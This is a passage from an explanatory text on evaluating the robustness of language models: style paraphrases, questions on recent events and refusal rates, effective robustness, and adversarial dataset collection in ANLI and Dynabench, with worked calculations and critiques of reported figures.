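| Misspellings, extra spaces and similar changes | 87.4% | 93.8% |
| Shakespearean words | 83.3% | 92.7% |
| Tweet, freer paraphrase | 81.0% | 90.6% |
| Shakespeare, freer paraphrase | 64.6% | 83.1% |
| Bible, freer paraphrase | 63.1% | 83.1% |
| Romantic poetry, freer paraphrase | 69.3% | 85.8% |

Both models scored lower on the rarer styles, and GPT-3.5's score fell far more. Some of the drop may come from paraphrases that changed the correct answer. With the cautious paraphrasing setting, GPT-3.5 scored 80.1% on Shakespeare, over 15 points more than with the freer one. But such changes can't easily explain the gap between the two models, because both were tested on the same sentences.

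Examples in a prompt can reduce the effect of an unfamiliar style if they are written in that style. GPT-3.5's accuracy on the biblical sentences was 65.0% with eight examples in ordinary English and 71.3% with eight in biblical style. For GPT-4 the difference was only 1.4 points. Yuan and colleagues found no general benefit from taking examples from the new dataset instead of the original one, except in question answering. Testers should at least report which kind of examples they used, since examples from the new domain give the model a chance to adapt to it.

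*aiXamine* still scores current models on 9,592 sentences from DecodingTrust. That is exactly 11 times 872, which matches the ten altered versions plus the originals, so about one sentence in eleven is probably ordinary SST-2 text. If so, a single average over all the sentences would somewhat understate the effect of style.

### Questions about recent events

In a second test, *DecodingTrust* uses multiple-choice news questions: 855 from 2020, which the models' training data should cover, and 263 from January to March 2023, which they should not. Here the best response to an unfamiliar item is often to decline to answer. Accuracy alone would penalise that, so the test also records the refusal rate and the accuracy on the questions that the model did answer. The three numbers are connected:

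$$\text{accuracy} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{accuracy when answering}$$

On the 2023 questions, GPT-4 refused to answer 72.6% of the time and was right on 73.6% of the rest, so its overall accuracy was 0.274 × 73.6% = 20.2%. GPT-3.5 had a higher overall accuracy, 44.5%, only because it refused less often (35.7%). When it answered, it was right slightly less often than GPT-4 (69.2%).

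Both models did far better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, even though the events were supposedly unknown to them. Some news questions are easy to answer from general knowledge.

A high refusal rate also doesn't by itself show that a model knows its limits. When the testers added "I don't know" to the options, GPT-4 became more cautious in general. It refused 89.0% of the 2023 questions, but also 36.7% of those from 2020, up from 14.7%. Its accuracy on the 2023 questions it did answer rose to 86.2%, but it answered only 29 of them.

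### What counts as out-of-domain for a large model

A tester usually knows which dataset a small model learned its task from and can choose a different one for the test. But developers train large models on huge collections of text and rarely publish the contents. A public dataset of hotel reviews may be in the training data, perhaps with its labels, and even if it is not, thousands of similar reviews almost certainly are.

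Researchers have taken different approaches to whether a dataset is out-of-domain for a language model. Yang, Tab and colleagues, who compared adversarial and out-of-domain robustness in 2024, assumed that their datasets were. In a separate study, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on GLUE-X but warned readers to treat the results with caution, and cited Wang and colleagues' 2023 study of ChatGPT on the lack of a suitable definition of out-of-domain data. Yuan and colleagues argue that testers can confirm only a shift in time, by using text that appeared after the model's training data ends.

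But recent text is not necessarily unusual text. A hotel review from last week is new to the model and may read just like one from 2019, so a good score on it shows only that the model did not need to memorise the answer. Biblical English has the opposite problem, being rare in reviews but plentiful in any large collection of books. A tester can claim that an item is *unseen* if it is recent or unpublished, and that it is *different from a named dataset* after comparing the two. "Out-of-domain" in the original sense requires knowing the training data. (Checks for leaked items and newly written tests help with the first claim but not the last.)

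*CLINIC*, a medical benchmark by Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), used the names of drugs approved in 2025 to test 13 models whose training data ends before then. The researchers used GPT-4 to insert these names into passages from MedlinePlus, a US government health website. The models then had to answer questions in 15 languages, with an instruction to refuse if they did not know the drug. In widely used languages such as English, Hindi and Spanish, refusal rates ranged from 22.6% to 94.5%. Commercial models, particularly Gemini 2.5 Pro, refused most often, while models specialised for medicine and small open-weight models generally did poorly.

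A model that answers questions about a drug absent from its training data is dangerous in a clinic, so the low scores are worrying. The high scores are harder to interpret, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. Asking the same questions about well-known drugs would show whether a model does this, as the 2020 news questions did for GPT-4. The test will also go out of date, since newer models' training data may include these drugs.

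CLINIC's refusal score also doesn't measure whether a model's *skill* carries over to new material. To test this, the tester could put all the necessary facts in the prompt, for example by giving the model a newly published drug leaflet and asking which hypotheses follow from it. The answer would then depend on reading the leaflet, and the tester could compare the model's accuracy on new and older leaflets.

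### Effective robustness

Models that do better on the original data usually do better on new data too, so a high score on a new domain may reflect general ability rather than robustness. Comparing models with the same in-domain score can help separate the two. In GLUE-X, T5-base and ELECTRA-base both average 85.9 on GLUE, but on the new data T5-base averages 70.1 and ELECTRA-base 67.8. T5-base looks more robust, though almost all of the difference comes from the two paraphrase tasks.

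Most models have no such twin. Effective robustness, a measure that Taori and colleagues proposed in 2020 for image classifiers, instead compares a model with a prediction based on many other models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a model's out-of-domain accuracy minus the accuracy predicted from its in-domain score.

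To make the prediction, the tester runs a range of ordinary models on both test sets and plots one score against the other. The points usually lie closer to a straight line after a logit transformation:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is an accuracy between 0 and 1. The transformation stretches the scale near both ends, so the step from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, counts for much more than the step from 50% to 51%. It also prevents the line from predicting an accuracy above 100%. The tester fits

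$$\text{logit}(\text{predicted out-of-domain accuracy}) = w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{in-domain accuracy}) + b$$

choosing the slope $w$ and the constant $b$ to bring the line as close as possible to the points. Reversing the transformation turns the result $z$ back into an accuracy, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Then

$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{actual} - \text{predicted out-of-domain accuracy}$$

Suppose the fit for an NLI task gives $w = 1$ and $b = -0.98$. For a model with 80% in-domain accuracy, logit(0.8) = ln 4 = 1.39. Subtracting 0.98 leaves 0.41, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 60% on the new domain. If the model scores 68% there, its effective robustness is 68 − 60 = 8 points.

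A second model scores 90% in-domain and 74% on the new domain. The line predicts about 77%, so the model's effective robustness is −3 points. A company labeling text from the new domain should still choose the second model, because it gets more items right. Effective robustness is more useful to researchers who want to know whether a training method adds robustness beyond what better in-domain accuracy would bring.

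The size of the drop can't be used to tell whether a model has effective robustness. On this line, a typical model with 70% in-domain accuracy would drop by 23 points and one with 90% by 13, although neither has any effective robustness. GLUE-X ranks models by proportional drop, and its top three models also have the three highest scores on the new data.

### When the line holds

The best evidence for such lines comes from images. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on pairs of datasets after applying a transformation much like the logit. They measured each line's fit by $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-domain scores that the line accounts for. Across 1,060 models trained on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, $R^2$ was 0.997 for a new test set that other researchers built by imitating the original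 procedure. For satellite photographs from later years, it was 0.984. Changing a model's design, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

The line did not fit the results for some kinds of artificial noise, or for images of tissue from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one, so a model's distance from the line means very little in such cases.

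In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models on SQuAD, which uses Wikipedia articles, and on 15 other datasets, including medical articles and Amazon reviews. For most fine-tuned models, accuracy on the other datasets followed a single trend with accuracy on SQuAD. Neither larger size nor training methods designed to increase robustness raised accuracy on the other datasets further above this trend.

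Models that had seen only a few SQuAD examples in the prompt, or none, lay well above the trend. The best model with examples in its prompt did about as well as the best fine-tuned model on the other 15 datasets, but scored over ten points lower on SQuAD. Its higher effective robustness therefore came entirely from its lower SQuAD score. The difference may still be meaningful, since fine-tuning can teach a model patterns that help only on SQuAD. But the prompted model was not fine-tuned on SQuAD, so the dataset was not "in-domain" for it in the same sense.

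Results from fine-tuning are consistent with this. Awadalla and colleagues found that the effective robustness of GPT-style models fell as the number of training examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Andreassen and colleagues found that the effective robustness of image models rose early in fine-tuning and then faded, often to nothing, while accuracy on both the old and the new data kept improving. Stopping early to preserve effective robustness would therefore have produced a model that was less accurate on both.

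Liu and colleagues tested the idea that models that learn a task from fewer examples are more robust because they have less chance to pick up shortcuts. They used 14 datasets for NLI, sentiment and question answering, and compared models at equal in-domain accuracy. Larger models needed fewer examples on all three tasks, but were more robust on average only for sentiment. More pre-training (the general training before fine-tuning) improved robustness in NLI and sentiment, but not on average in question answering. Models that saw no examples were no more robust than lightly fine-tuned ones, unlike in the question-answering study.

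The sentiment result has an exception. When models were trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, larger models did better on SST-2 but not on IMDb, so their effective robustness fell. SST-2 consists of single sentences and IMDb of whole paragraphs, and larger models were no better at handling the extra length. A company whose users write long reviews would not have seen this problem in an average over several new datasets.

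For some text datasets, no single line relates models' scores on the original data to their scores on new data. In BOSS, Yuan and colleagues found that as scores on MNLI rose, scores on the new NLI data first fell and then rose. They suggest that middling models learn shortcuts such as counting shared words, while better ones learn the task. For toxic comments, accuracy on an adversarial test set fell steadily as accuracy on the original data rose. Yang and colleagues also report an inverse relation for MRPC, where T5-small scored 89.1 on the original data and 71.6 on the new data, while RoBERTa-large scored 92.4 and 65.2. Testers should therefore check on a plot that the scores follow a line before calculating a model's distance from it.

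### Models with different training data

Effective robustness is ambiguous when the models are trained on different data. Suppose model A is trained on film reviews and scores 90% on films, 80% on products and 78% on hotels, while model B is trained on product reviews and scores 80% on films, 90% on products and 78% on hotels. B seems more robust if the tester uses films as the in-domain test, because it matches A on hotels despite scoring lower on films, but A seems more robust if the tester uses products.

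Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, found this reversal in image models trained on two different photo collections. Whichever collection served as the in-domain test, the models trained on the other one appeared more robust. Their solution is to use one in-domain test for each source of training data and predict from both scores together:

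$$\text{logit}(\text{predicted accuracy}) = w_1 \cdot \text{logit}(a_1) + w_2 \cdot \text{logit}(a_2) + b$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the model's accuracies on the two in-domain tests. The fit is now a plane instead of a line. In the invented example, a plane that gives equal weight to films and products predicts the same hotel score for A and B, so neither comes out ahead.

The correction can remove most of an apparent advantage. Shi and colleagues compared 148 models trained on CIFAR-10, on the larger ImageNet collection, or on both. When CIFAR-10 was the only in-domain test, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of 3.9 points on one new test set. When both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were used as in-domain tests, that average fell to 0.6 points, and the typical error of the predictions fell from 2.2 points to 1.0.

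This remedy is only partly available for current language models. It requires enough models to fit a plane and a test set that matches each model's training data, which outsiders can't build if that data is undisclosed. Testers can still use several established datasets as reference points and check whether a model stays above the prediction whichever ones they use. If its advantage disappears when the reference changes, the first result probably reflected the model's training data.

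## Having people write examples that fool a model, as in ANLI

A model may do well on a dataset from another domain simply because few of the examples happen to test its weaknesses. Researchers can instead pay people to look for those weaknesses. They write an example, see how the model answers, and try again until it makes a mistake. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) used this method over three rounds to collect ANLI's roughly 169,000 examples.

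### One round, step by step

In each round, the writers try to fool a target model. This published example comes from round 2, when the target was RoBERTa.

1. The writer, a crowd worker, receives a premise and a target label. Here the premise is a Wikipedia passage about melee weapons, which are for fighting at close quarters, unlike ranged weapons, which work from further away. The target label is contradiction, which the instructions call "definitely incorrect".
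2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model: "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."
3. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label. It predicts entailment, so the attempt has worked. If it had predicted contradiction, the writer would have tried again with the same passage and label, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds.
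4. The writer gives a reason, in this case that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.
5. Two other people check the label. One chooses contradiction and the other neutral, so a third person breaks the tie by choosing contradiction. The example keeps its label, and the writer earns a bonus.

The person who chose neutral had a reasonable argument. The passage contrasts two kinds of weapon but doesn't say that a weapon can't be both, and a spear can be either held or thrown.

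When two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's, the example went into the training data with their label. If no two of the three labels matched, Nie and colleagues threw the example away. They also kept the examples that the model got right, but only for training and without checking the labels. The development and test sets contain only confirmed model errors, and part of the test set comes from writers whose work is not in the training data. At the end of the round, the researchers trained a new model on the enlarged data and made it the next target.

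### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | A group of RoBERTa models | A group of RoBERTa models |
| Target's training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of premises | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, RTE |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
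| Development / test items | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,200 / 1,200 |
| Errors before checking | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
| Validated model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Mean / median tries per confirmed error | 3.4 / 2 | 6.4 / 4 | 6.4 / 4 |

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset that the researchers converted to NLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the software picked one of several RoBERTa models at random for each turn, so that writers could not simply exploit the quirks of a single model.

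The validated model error rate is the share of all submitted examples that other people confirmed the target model got wrong. It fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2, which suggests that RoBERTa was much harder to fool than BERT. The higher limit on tries may explain some of the fall, since a writer stuck on a passage could submit ten failed examples instead of five. The small rise in round 3 comes from the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.92%.

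### The 2019 results

These are accuracies on the test sets, where guessing would give 33.3%. "Everything" means SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |
| BERT | Everything | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | Everything | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
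| RoBERTa | Everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

BERT scored zero on round 1 because it was the target model in that round, and the test set contains only examples it got wrong. The RoBERTa targets scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. They scored above zero because each example had to fool only one model in the group, but their scores were still far below chance, which shows that the models in a group shared most of their weaknesses.

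None of these figures estimates how often a model errs in ordinary use. The RoBERTa models scored about 20% on the round 3 test, which leaves out every example where they agreed with the writer. They agreed with the writers on 83% of everything submitted in that round, even though the writers were trying to fool them.

Later rounds were harder for all three kinds of model. RoBERTa's large lead over BERT in round 1 almost disappeared in rounds 2 and 3, where the writers were trying to fool RoBERTa. This put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, which matters when comparing the models.

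### Checking other explanations

To test whether a model can answer without the premise, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with a simpler classifier. When trained on SNLI and MNLI hypotheses, it scored 62.0% on MNLI but only 29% to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI, so the old datasets' shortcuts don't also solve ANLI. A writer who used "never" in a contradiction would usually have failed to fool the model, so such examples seldom reached the test set.

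However, ANLI has cues of its own. When the training data also included ANLI's hypotheses, the premise-blind model scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3. The full model, which could read the premise, did only 2.6 points better on round 2 and 1.6 points better on round 3. Nie and colleagues considered whether poor training data explained these results, but RoBERTa trained on ANLI alone scored 86.3% on MNLI, about as well as BERT trained on nearly six times as many examples from SNLI and MNLI. They concluded that the test sets were very difficult. That is plausible, but it also means that the full model's 44.4% on round 3 is hardly any evidence of inference.

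The remaining cues are fairly weak. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It scored 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds and 54.3% on MNLI.

To test whether ANLI helps only because it adds more data, Nie and colleagues replaced part of SNLI and MNLI with the same number of ANLI examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 73.3% on the round 1 development set, from 24.8% to 42.4% on round 2 and from 31.1% to 40.5% on round 3. The amount of data therefore can't explain the gain. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI stayed within 0.1 points, so the new examples didn't hurt performance there, but the claim that they improve it has little support.

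To show whether training on ANLI carries over to other tests, the table compares RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER with RoBERTa trained on those three and ANLI. The NLI stress tests are sets of items that other researchers generated by rule in 2018, with each set probing one weakness. SNLI-Hard consists of the SNLI items that a classifier shown only the hypothesis gets wrong.

| Test | Without ANLI | With ANLI |
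|---|---|---|
| Numerical reasoning | 62.1% | 80.6% |
| Antonyms | 81.6% | 85.9% |
| Negation | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| Word overlap | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Spelling errors | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Length | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| SNLI-Hard | 84.5% | 84.7% |

(Where a stress test has two halves, the figures are for the one based on MNLI's familiar genres.)

Training on ANLI improves more than performance on ANLI itself, since numerical reasoning improved sharply. Antonyms also improved. Nie and colleagues list negation and word overlap among the areas where ANLI is particularly useful, but neither really changed in their own results. They may have been comparing their models with much weaker ones from 2017 and 2018, which every model in the study beat.

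Nie and colleagues reserved some writers for the test set to check whether models just learn the writers' habits. RoBERTa trained on everything scored 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set and 49.7% on items by the reserved writers. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, but this one appeared only after training on ANLI. Before that, RoBERTa scored 33.7% on the reserved writers' items and 32.8% overall, so those items were not harder to begin with. Training on ANLI then added 20.9 points overall but only 16.0 points on the reserved writers' items. BERT shows a similar gap, which widens as each round is added to the training data. About three-quarters of the gain carried over to new writers, which rules out habits as the main explanation. The rest probably came from learning how particular people write.

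### Which inferences fool models

A developer can't tell from a score of 44% what to fix. In *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2022) classified all 3,200 development items by the kinds of inference a person needs to reach the correct label. A linguist spent several hundred hours applying 40 tags, which fall into the five main groups below and a sixth for faulty items. An item can belong to several groups.

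| Group | What the reader has to do, for example | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Work out an age from a date | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Handle negation, comparisons, synonyms or idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference | See that two names mean the same person | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky | Notice changed word order, an implied meaning or a pun | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
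| Reasoning | Use outside facts or judge what is likely | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

The most common group, reasoning, includes a news report about a motorcyclist who collided with a lamppost, paired with the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary." People chose entailment because they know lampposts don't move, but the model predicted neutral because the report doesn't mention whether the lamppost was moving.

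Numerical items became half as common by round 3. The change in sources explains this better than the possibility, discussed by Williams and colleagues, that target models learned about numbers from earlier rounds and writers had to find other tricks. Only 3.5% of the items based on fiction are numerical, compared with 39.7% of those based on Wikipedia, whose articles often open with dates. The published percentages imply that about 40% of the Wikipedia items in round 3 were numerical, the same as in round 1. RoBERTa got better at the numerical stress test, but people with a passage full of dates could still fool it with numbers.

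Williams and colleagues also tested eight models on each group. The best, ALBERT, gave the correct label an average probability of 0.64 on numerical items, 0.61 on reference and reasoning items, and 0.56 on tricky ones. These differences are modest, so no single type of inference explains the low scores. Among the common narrower types, the hardest involved outside facts, negation, word order and recognising when two expressions refer to the same thing.

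The boundaries between types are partly a matter of opinion. A second linguist tagged 300 items and agreed with the first on 72% of decisions about the main groups. Williams and colleagues put chance agreement at 50%. In their 2020 preprint, Cohen's kappa was only 0.34 for these groups, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### How good are the labels?

Searching for a model's errors also finds errors by the people who write the examples. Suppose writers submit 1,000 hypotheses, 50 of them with a wrong or doubtful label, and the model answers as a careful expert would except for 10 real mistakes. It will seem to make 60 mistakes, but 50 of those will be the writers'. This share grows as the model improves. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that, at the extreme, a careful person could score 0% on a test set made this way.

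In ANLI, verifiers confirmed 62% of the model's apparent errors in round 1 (18.33 / 29.68), but only 49% in rounds 2 and 3. Without this check, about half of the test items in those later rounds would have had labels that other people did not accept.

Checking removed most of the bad labels. The linguist who tagged the development sets disagreed with 3.3% of the labels in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and marked roughly another 3% to 5% of items as ambiguous. These figures may be too low, because the linguist's job was to explain how a reader reaches the official label, which probably made them inclined to accept it.

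Some of the accepted labels are still debatable. In one item from round 3, Greg "gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing", and the hypothesis is that he gave *some* of it. The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because in conversation "some" usually suggests "not all". The model predicted entailment, which is correct if "some" means "at least some", as it does in formal logic.

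Other labels have gone out of date. A round 2 premise describes a 2004 horror film, *Toolbox Murders*, and the 1978 film it is based on. The hypothesis "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old" was true when it was written in 2019. A model that correctly calculates the ages in 2026 gets 48 and 22, and is marked wrong.

Nie and colleagues did not measure human accuracy on the finished test set, as Nangia and Bowman did for GLUE, but the verifiers' decisions allow a rough estimate. Verifiers agreed with the writer's label 86.1% of the time in round 1, 84.6% in round 2 and 83.9% in round 3. These percentages appear to cover the first two verifiers' decisions on development and test items. For every such item, either both of them agreed with the writer, or one did and a third person then took the writer's side. If $x$ is the share of items on which both agreed, then

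$$\text{average agreement} = \frac{1 + x}{2}$$

For round 1, this gives $x = 2 \times 0.861 - 1 = 0.72$, so one of the first two verifiers rejected the label on about 28% of the items. The same calculation gives about 32% for round 3.

A single crowd worker would therefore score about 85% on ANLI, and even that is an overestimate, because the test set excludes items that both verifiers rejected. A majority vote should do better. On MNLI, individual checkers agreed with the writer 85.2% of the time, while Nangia and Bowman's majority of five was right on 92%. If ANLI is similar, once a model scored somewhere in the 90s, its remaining errors would reflect problems with the labels more than weaknesses in the model. In November 2026, Grok 4.7 had the highest average over the three rounds, 77.9%, among the eight language models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. They did not test the strongest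 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

That seems to leave room for improvement, but nobody can be sure how much without looking at the errors. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, read 40 MNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found some ambiguity in every one. They did not do the same for ANLI. A more thorough check would be to collect many labels for each item, as Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) did when they had 100 people label each of 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI.

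Language models can also take over the writing and checking. In *VAULT*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) had one model write hypotheses, kept those that fooled a small RoBERTa model, and then kept only those whose label three other language models all accepted. After training on the results, RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI rose from 88.5% to 92.6%. This is a cheap way to improve a small model, but it is less suitable for testing a strong one. If the judges share a weakness with the model under test, they will reject exactly the examples that would have revealed it. (*VAULT* also reports a gain on ANLI, but from a starting score of 75% for a small model trained on SNLI. In 2019 a larger RoBERTa trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 31%, so the two test set-ups are probably not comparable.)

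### What an ANLI score measures

An ANLI score is a model's accuracy on hypotheses that fooled BERT or RoBERTa in 2019 and whose labels other people confirmed. To do well, a model has to combine several sentences with everyday knowledge, mostly without the shortcuts in SNLI and MNLI. This makes ANLI a harder and more informative test of inference than either dataset.

ANLI is of little use for testing robustness to typing errors. A linguist found misspellings in only about 5% to 6% of the development items, and these were accidental rather than part of the test. Training on ANLI made no difference to RoBERTa's score on the spelling stress test. ANLI also doesn't test whether a model's answers stay the same when the prompt changes, since each item has one wording and the tester chooses the instructions around it.

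The most important limit is that nobody wrote these examples against the model now being tested. RoBERTa, trained on the same data as BERT, got 47.6% of the round 1 items right, although every one of them had fooled BERT. That score alone might make RoBERTa look more resistant to this kind of attack than it was. When writers in round 2 could see RoBERTa's own answers, they typically needed about four tries to fool it, even though it had by then trained on the round 1 examples.

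## Renewing the test as models improve, with Dynabench

The three rounds of ANLI ended in 2019, and models have improved since. To find out how easily people can fool a newer model, researchers have to have writers try to fool it and collect the new examples. In September 2020, Facebook (now Meta) launched Dynabench, a website for doing this repeatedly. The company argued in its launch post that the real measure of an AI system is how often it makes errors when people interact with it, not its accuracy on a fixed dataset.

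### One round on the platform

A round starts when the researchers who run a task upload texts and choose one or more target models. The platform hosts the models, so a writer needs only a web browser to get the models' answers almost immediately.

Suppose a writer tries to fool a sentiment model with the negative sentence "The waiter was as friendly as a parking ticket." Dynabench shows the model's probability for each label, which is highest for "positive". The writer can then open a view of how much each word contributed to this prediction. The view uses integrated gradients, a method that moves in small steps from a blank input to the real sentence and adds up each word's effect on the score along the way. If "friendly" has by far the largest value, sarcastic comparisons may be worth trying again.

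Next, the writer explains why the label is correct and why the model might have got it wrong. If the model was right, Kiela and colleagues ask the writer what might have fooled it instead. Checking and retraining follow as in ANLI.

### The first four tasks

Dynabench started with four tasks in English, and the teams running them differed on who should write the examples and what to give the writers.

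For NLI, Dynabench continued ANLI with a fourth round. Its passages come from a more varied set of Wikipedia's featured articles, and its target models are two with different designs instead of several versions of RoBERTa.

For question answering, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, had already collected the first round. Crowd workers read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. A model can give a correct answer that differs by a word or two, so the researchers measured the overlap:

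$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{words in common}}{\text{words in writer's answer} + \text{words in model's answer}}$$

If the writer highlights "New York" and the model answers "New York City", the overlap is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 80%. The model's answer counted as right if the overlap was above 40%. Workers beat an older model called BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. However, the questions that fooled stronger models were also harder for people. A single human checker's average overlap with the writer's answer was 78.5% on the BiDAF questions and 73.7% on the RoBERTa ones.

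For the first round of the sentiment task, *DynaSent* (Potts, Geiger and colleagues, 2020) used sentences from Yelp reviews that a model had probably misclassified, such as those it labeled positive in one-star reviews. Five people labeled each sentence. In the second round, crowd workers tried to fool a new model, either by writing a sentence from scratch or by editing one from a real review. Many of those who wrote from scratch found the same trick, and dozens of examples report someone's opinion and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The edited sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary, so the team used only these in its test set, which was sensible because a test full of one trick measures little else.

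In *Learning from the Worst*, a study of hate speech detection, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowd workers. From the second round on, half of the entries were small edits that reversed the label, for example by changing a claim that a group is a threat into a statement that it is not. The annotators also began reusing one sentence and changing only the group it named. The researchers banned such sentences because a model easily learns to classify them. In the third and fourth rounds, the annotators drew on real hateful posts.

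### The validated model error rate

Dynabench's main measure is the same validated model error rate as in ANLI, or vMER for short:

$$\text{vMER} = \frac{\text{model errors that other people confirmed}}{\text{all examples submitted}}$$

If writers submit 1,000 examples, the model disagrees with 300 of the writers' labels and the checkers confirm 240 of those, the vMER is 24%. A lower rate is better for the model. Kiela and colleagues published these figures in 2021:

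| Task | vMER | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 33.24% | 170,294 | 4 |
| Question answering | 33.74% | 36,406 | 2 |
| Sentiment | 35.00% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | 41,255 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues warn that the error rates are not necessarily comparable across tasks, because the interfaces and target models differ, so the rates don't show that models were worst at hate speech. Trained annotators who spend months on one task will also probably find more weaknesses than crowd workers who stay for an hour. What counts as an error varies too. A question-answering model can be partly wrong and still pass the 40% threshold, whereas a hate speech model has only two possible labels.

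The NLI figure is also hard to reconcile with the rate of 9.52% that Nie and colleagues reported over ANLI's three rounds. Those rounds supply 169,265 of the NLI examples in the table, which leaves 1,029 for the fourth round. Even if every one of those 1,029 had fooled the model, the rate for all four rounds would be only about 10%.

The likely explanation is that 33.24% describes the fourth round alone. A whole number of errors among 1,029 examples gives exactly this figure, and the same is true of question answering, where Bartolo and colleagues' 36,000 questions leave 406 new ones:

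$$\frac{342}{1029} = 33.24\% \qquad\qquad \frac{137}{406} = 33.74\%$$

This is unlikely to be a coincidence. Only about 10% of all two-decimal percentages can come from a whole number out of 1,029, and about 4% from a whole number out of 406. Also, all 36,000 earlier questions had fooled their target models, so including them would have made the rate much higher.

Kiela and colleagues take the table as clear evidence that language processing is "far from solved". For two of the four tasks, that evidence seems to consist of about 1,400 examples from rounds that had only just begun. It is unclear why the fourth NLI round's rate was almost four times the third's 8.60%. Different people may have written the examples. Kiela and colleagues expected language experts to fool models far more often than crowd workers do, and a newly launched research website probably attracts experts.

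The other two figures don't match the teams' own reports either. Vidgen and colleagues give 36.6% for the same 41,255 entries, not 43.90%. Potts and colleagues' second round has exactly 19,975 examples, but they put the writers' success rate at about 19%. They did not count sentences that the checkers labelled as mixed, a label the model could not give. Those make up about 17% of the round, so counting them as errors would bring the rate to around 36%, close to the 35.00% in the table. The teams' papers are a better source for citing error rates on these tasks because they report the rounds separately.

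### Does a falling rate mean a better model?

The rate is more informative when researchers follow one task over time. In the hate speech task, it fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. Vidgen and colleagues think this understates the improvement, because the annotators became more skilled. But the instructions and the kinds of entry also changed between rounds, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the fall is due to the model.

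In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence from an experiment with a control group. They collected 20 rounds of NLI examples about the same ten passages, with only two labels (entailed or not). One group of crowd workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second group tried to fool the original model throughout, and a third wrote examples without any model. Workers fooled the retrained model less often over time, but their success rate against the original model stayed roughly constant. Since the groups worked in parallel under the same rules, the difference must come mostly from the retraining. The error rate therefore does track how hard a model is to fool when the passages and rules are held constant.

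### Objections to a moving test

Kiela and colleagues answer a list of objections to their method, some more convincingly than others.

Writers trying to fool a model may produce text that nobody would otherwise write. Kiela and colleagues accept this risk and recommend testing on ordinary examples as well. Giving writers real sentences to edit also helps, as the sentiment task showed.

Writers may also focus too much on one model's weaknesses, and their examples may then be of little use for testing other models. Kiela and colleagues propose using several models with different designs as targets. They admit that this can't cover designs that don't exist yet, but they assume that current models, taken together, are good enough for their mistakes to be a reasonable guide to those of future models.

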